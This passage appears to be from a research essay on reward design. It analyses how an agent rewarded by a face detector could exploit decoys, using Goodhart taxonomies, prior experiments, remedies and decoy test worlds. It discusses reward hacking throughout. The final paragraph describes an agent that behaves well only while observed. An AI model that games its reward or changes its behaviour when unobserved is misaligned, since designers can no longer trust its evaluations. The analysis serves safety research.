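Exaggerated faces are closer to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes the metric into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the metric rests on a simplified rule that works well enough in the cases people have observed. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up. The detector's mistake fits the first version better, because a detector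 that treats bigger eyes as better evidence of a face may sort real faces correctly and still go wrong for eyes larger than anyone's. *Embedded Agency* says that extremal failures are harder to foresee, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Some strong responses to exaggerated faces fall outside the scope of this section. In some ramp-tuned face cells, the response keeps rising only within the natural range, so the detector is still working in conditions that suit it. Make-up that makes a caregiver's eyes look larger raises the detector's score, but the caregiver is still present.

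If the agent draws a face on the wall, it changes the metric without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, a kind of *causal Goodhart*, and give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which does not improve learning. An agent that kept redrawing its picture and saved whatever raised its reward would be searching in much the same way as researchers who evolved images for single neurons, and its best picture might not look like a face to anyone else.

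Metric manipulation, in the strict sense, is something the regulator does, so the label fits poorly here, where the designers are the regulator and the agent does the drawing. Manheim and Garrabrant call this situation the *cobra effect*, after a supposed reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator gives someone an incentive tied to the metric, and that person finds a way to raise the metric without serving the goal.

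Suppose a simulated shopkeeper learns that the agent approaches faces and paints one on the shop door to attract it. This is *adversarial Goodhart*, because the shopkeeper exploits the agent's metric for another purpose. If a child taped a drawing of a face to the same door with no such plan, the agent would respond the same way, but the case would not be adversarial.

From the designers' point of view, almost every case involves an agent with an incentive, so the cobra effect could cover them all. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this with a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent's own search produces regressional or extremal errors. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that it is defined by agents while other forms are defined by statistics. The face examples support both objections. The four forms are more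 useful here as a checklist for finding failures than as categories for sorting them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies the law by how much damage it does. Pushing the metric further is useless for the goal in the weak form and harmful in the strong form. The free-moving agent in the invented example is a case of the weak form, since looking at the wall while the caregiver is out adds reward without changing the amount of contact. The exaggerated texture turns it into the strong form, because the agent then has no reason to look at the caregiver.

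El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the gap between goal and metric has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are not so rare. This suggests avoiding detectors whose response can rise without limit. That wouldn't be enough, though, because the agent would still choose the wall pattern, which gets an ordinary score.

### What researchers have built

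Several research groups have built parts of such an agent. In 2003 James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen published a computer model of how newborns might come to prefer faces. Before its simulated birth, a network resembling the early visual system learned from internally generated patterns like those the brain might produce during sleep, including three blobs in a triangle. It then favoured face-like pictures much as newborns do, and went on learning from real faces. A crude preference for faces could therefore come from learning before birth, without the genes specifying a finished template. The model had no body and received no reward, so it couldn't seek out false alarms.

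In 2006, Nicholas Butko, Ian Fasel and Javier Movellan used responsiveness to train a face detector. Their baby robot made sounds and listened for replies. When the timing of the replies suggested that someone was answering, it treated its camera pictures as examples of a person. After about six minutes of experience, it could find people in new pictures. It also preferred drawings of faces to other drawings, although it had never seen a drawing before.

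The robot learned from people who answered it, yet the detector it acquired also responded to a drawing, which can't answer. So in the invented example, if the designers used responsiveness only to train the detector and then let the detector supply the reward by itself, a picture on the wall could trigger the reward.

Models of gaze following come closer to having a face detector supply the reward. In a 2006 model by Jochen Triesch and colleagues, a simulated infant earned reward for looking at its caregiver and at interesting objects, and the reward faded the longer the infant looked at the same thing. The infant learned to look where the caregiver was looking, because interesting objects were often there. But the simulation attached the reward directly to the caregiver, without using a detector that could mistake something else for a face.

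Justin Wood's laboratory raises newborn animals and simulated agents in matching environments to compare what they learn. In 2024 Joshua McGraw, Donsuk Lee and Wood reported that simulated fish, raised together in virtual tanks, came to swim in groups and to prefer fish that looked like their tank mates. Their reward came from curiosity, not a built-in social signal. Some social behaviour can therefore develop without a hardwired social reward, which weakens the case for needing one, though grouping is far simpler than compassion. *Value Internalization* (2024) examines how, at a later stage of development, an agent might acquire values from social and cultural learning and then act on them by itself.

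None of these projects tested whether an agent rewarded by a face detector would leave a partner for a decoy. Byrnes's posts argue mainly from theory and everyday human behaviour. On this evidence, the failure is only a prediction, but it is well founded because it follows from how reinforcement learning works.

The *noisy TV* problem in curiosity research is a close parallel. Some agents earn reward whenever they fail to predict what they see next, which encourages them to explore. A television showing random pictures is never predictable, so the reward never runs out. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze and let agents change the channel. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress in finding the maze's goal, although some eventually learned to reach it reliably.

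In both cases the agent finds an easy source of the proxy reward and neglects what the designers wanted. But the television holds the agent by always showing something new, while the face on the wall gives the same reward however familiar it becomes, so a remedy for one trap may make the other worse.

### Several cues at once

Byrnes believes that human detectors use several cues, including faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. In the sketch of the human system, any one cue can switch on the flag, so a face without a voice would be enough. An artificial agent could have a stricter rule that requires all of them.

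If four cues were independent and each matched 10% of the objects in a house, only one object in 10,000 would match all four. But the cues are not independent in toys. A talking doll has a face, a voice and a soft body because its makers wanted it to resemble a person. Requiring all four cues also means missing more real people. A caregiver who is asleep or on the telephone would give the agent no reward, and the agent might learn to pester people until they answered.

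The designers could also improve each detector. Byrnes notes that machine learning can already produce good detectors of human speech, for example, and leans towards tuning the agent to people rather than animals. The tests of machine vision suggest that tuning it this way would help, since training on animal faces made a detector respond to more illusory faces.

Even an accurate face detector makes errors that an agent can find. Suppose each face-like object has a 1.1% chance of fooling the agent's detector, the rate measured for RetinaFace. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 such objects fools it is about two in three. Engineers can tolerate false alarms that seldom occur, but an agent that remembers where its rewards came from can keep returning to the object that fooled its detector.

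### Letting the detector teach

Another approach is to use the detector's output only to direct the agent's attention, and not as a reward. The agent would then only glance at a face on the wall. This resembles the role that Morton and Johnson gave to CONSPEC, which keeps a baby's gaze on faces while a separate system learns about them. But the agent would have no reason to seek people out unless something else about them were rewarding.

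In Byrnes's scheme, the reward depends on how other people seem to feel. Feelings are harder to fake than a face, but a picture could still do it. A poster of a smiling friend shows someone who is always pleased, and painted eyes that look straight out might seem to give the agent constant approval. Illusory faces might work too, since people rated about a third of them as happy. To resist these effects, the agent would have to use what it knows about posters and walls when it judges feelings.

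Byrnes also expects people to get some social reward when nobody else is there. Imagining a friend's admiration gives a faint version of the pleasure of being admired, and Byrnes thinks pride grows out of this. So reward without a partner isn't always a fault, but it becomes one when it replaces contact the designers wanted the agent to have.

The detector can also be used to train a model. *Reward Function Design* describes a learned model of what a person is, which updates only while the hardwired cues are active. At other times the model still runs but doesn't learn. Byrnes uses this to explain why people don't gradually unlearn their concern for absent friends. In an artificial agent, the reward could then depend on the learned model, which could use far more information than the three blobs the detector responds to.

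However, decoys could corrupt what the model learns. The wall pattern also sets off the hardwired cue, so the model would learn from it as though it were a person. If the free-moving agent spent 30 steps with its caregiver and 70 at the wall, 70% of its examples of a "person" would show the wall. Requiring a response before the model updates would exclude those examples. The model would then learn only from examples that passed this strict test, but it would be flexible enough to recognise the caregiver during quiet moments too. The baby robot's preference for drawings shows that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

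The designers might also stop the learning early. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, last revised 2025) sketches how this might work when a gosling imprints on its mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the midbrain trains a learned model to recognize the mother. The model then stops updating permanently, so later decoys can't change it, and the gosling finds it rewarding to stay near whatever matches it. But a mistake made in those three hours would also be permanent, and goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes.

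Freezing the agent's motivations as well would stop it from learning to prefer the wall. *Reward Function Design* considers halting all such updates after a set time and rejects this as too crude. Byrnes finds pausing only certain updates more promising, but the agent's values would then depend heavily on what happened to it before each pause.

### Reward that fades

A reward that shrinks with repetition would make any single decoy less attractive. Suppose the reward for an unchanging picture falls by 10% at each step. The wall pattern then gives 0.7, 0.63, 0.567 and so on, and the total never exceeds 7 however long the agent stays. Without fading, the agent would collect 70 in the first 100 steps. A caregiver's face moves and changes expression, so its reward would fade more slowly.

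If the reward for a decoy recovers while the agent is away, the agent can keep collecting it by rotating among several decoys. A screen that showed a new face at every step would be even more effective because the reward would never fade. This would be a version of the noisy TV problem using only faces. Fading could also weaken the agent's attachment to a long-term caregiver, which is the opposite of what most designers would want.

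### Test worlds with decoys

The designers can test whichever remedy they choose in a world that contains decoys. The house could include face-like stains, textures with a range of eye sizes, a mirror, drawing materials, a talking toy, a screen of changing faces and a second agent that gains something by attracting the first. Varying one decoy at a time would show which property holds the agent's attention, as it did with the gull chicks' rods. An otherwise identical house without decoys would show how much contact the agent has when nothing distracts it.

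An evaluation would need to measure both the share of reward that the agent collects with no partner present and how much contact it loses compared with the house without decoys. The free-moving agent in the invented example gets about two-thirds of its reward from the wall but loses no contact. An agent that had found the exaggerated texture would lose all contact. The first measurement alone would make these two agents look more alike than they are.

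The designers should also let the agents learn for a long time, because an agent that hasn't yet discovered the toy will look just like one that has discovered it and prefers the caregiver. Placing each agent in front of every decoy at least once would distinguish the two cases.

A good result would still cover only the decoys the designers had thought of, and a more capable agent might find or make others. *Reward Function Design* raises a more serious worry about powerful agents whose reward depends only on what can be observed from outside. Such an agent could learn to behave well only where misbehaviour would be noticed. It might stay beside its caregiver throughout the test, then go over to the wall once nobody was recording.
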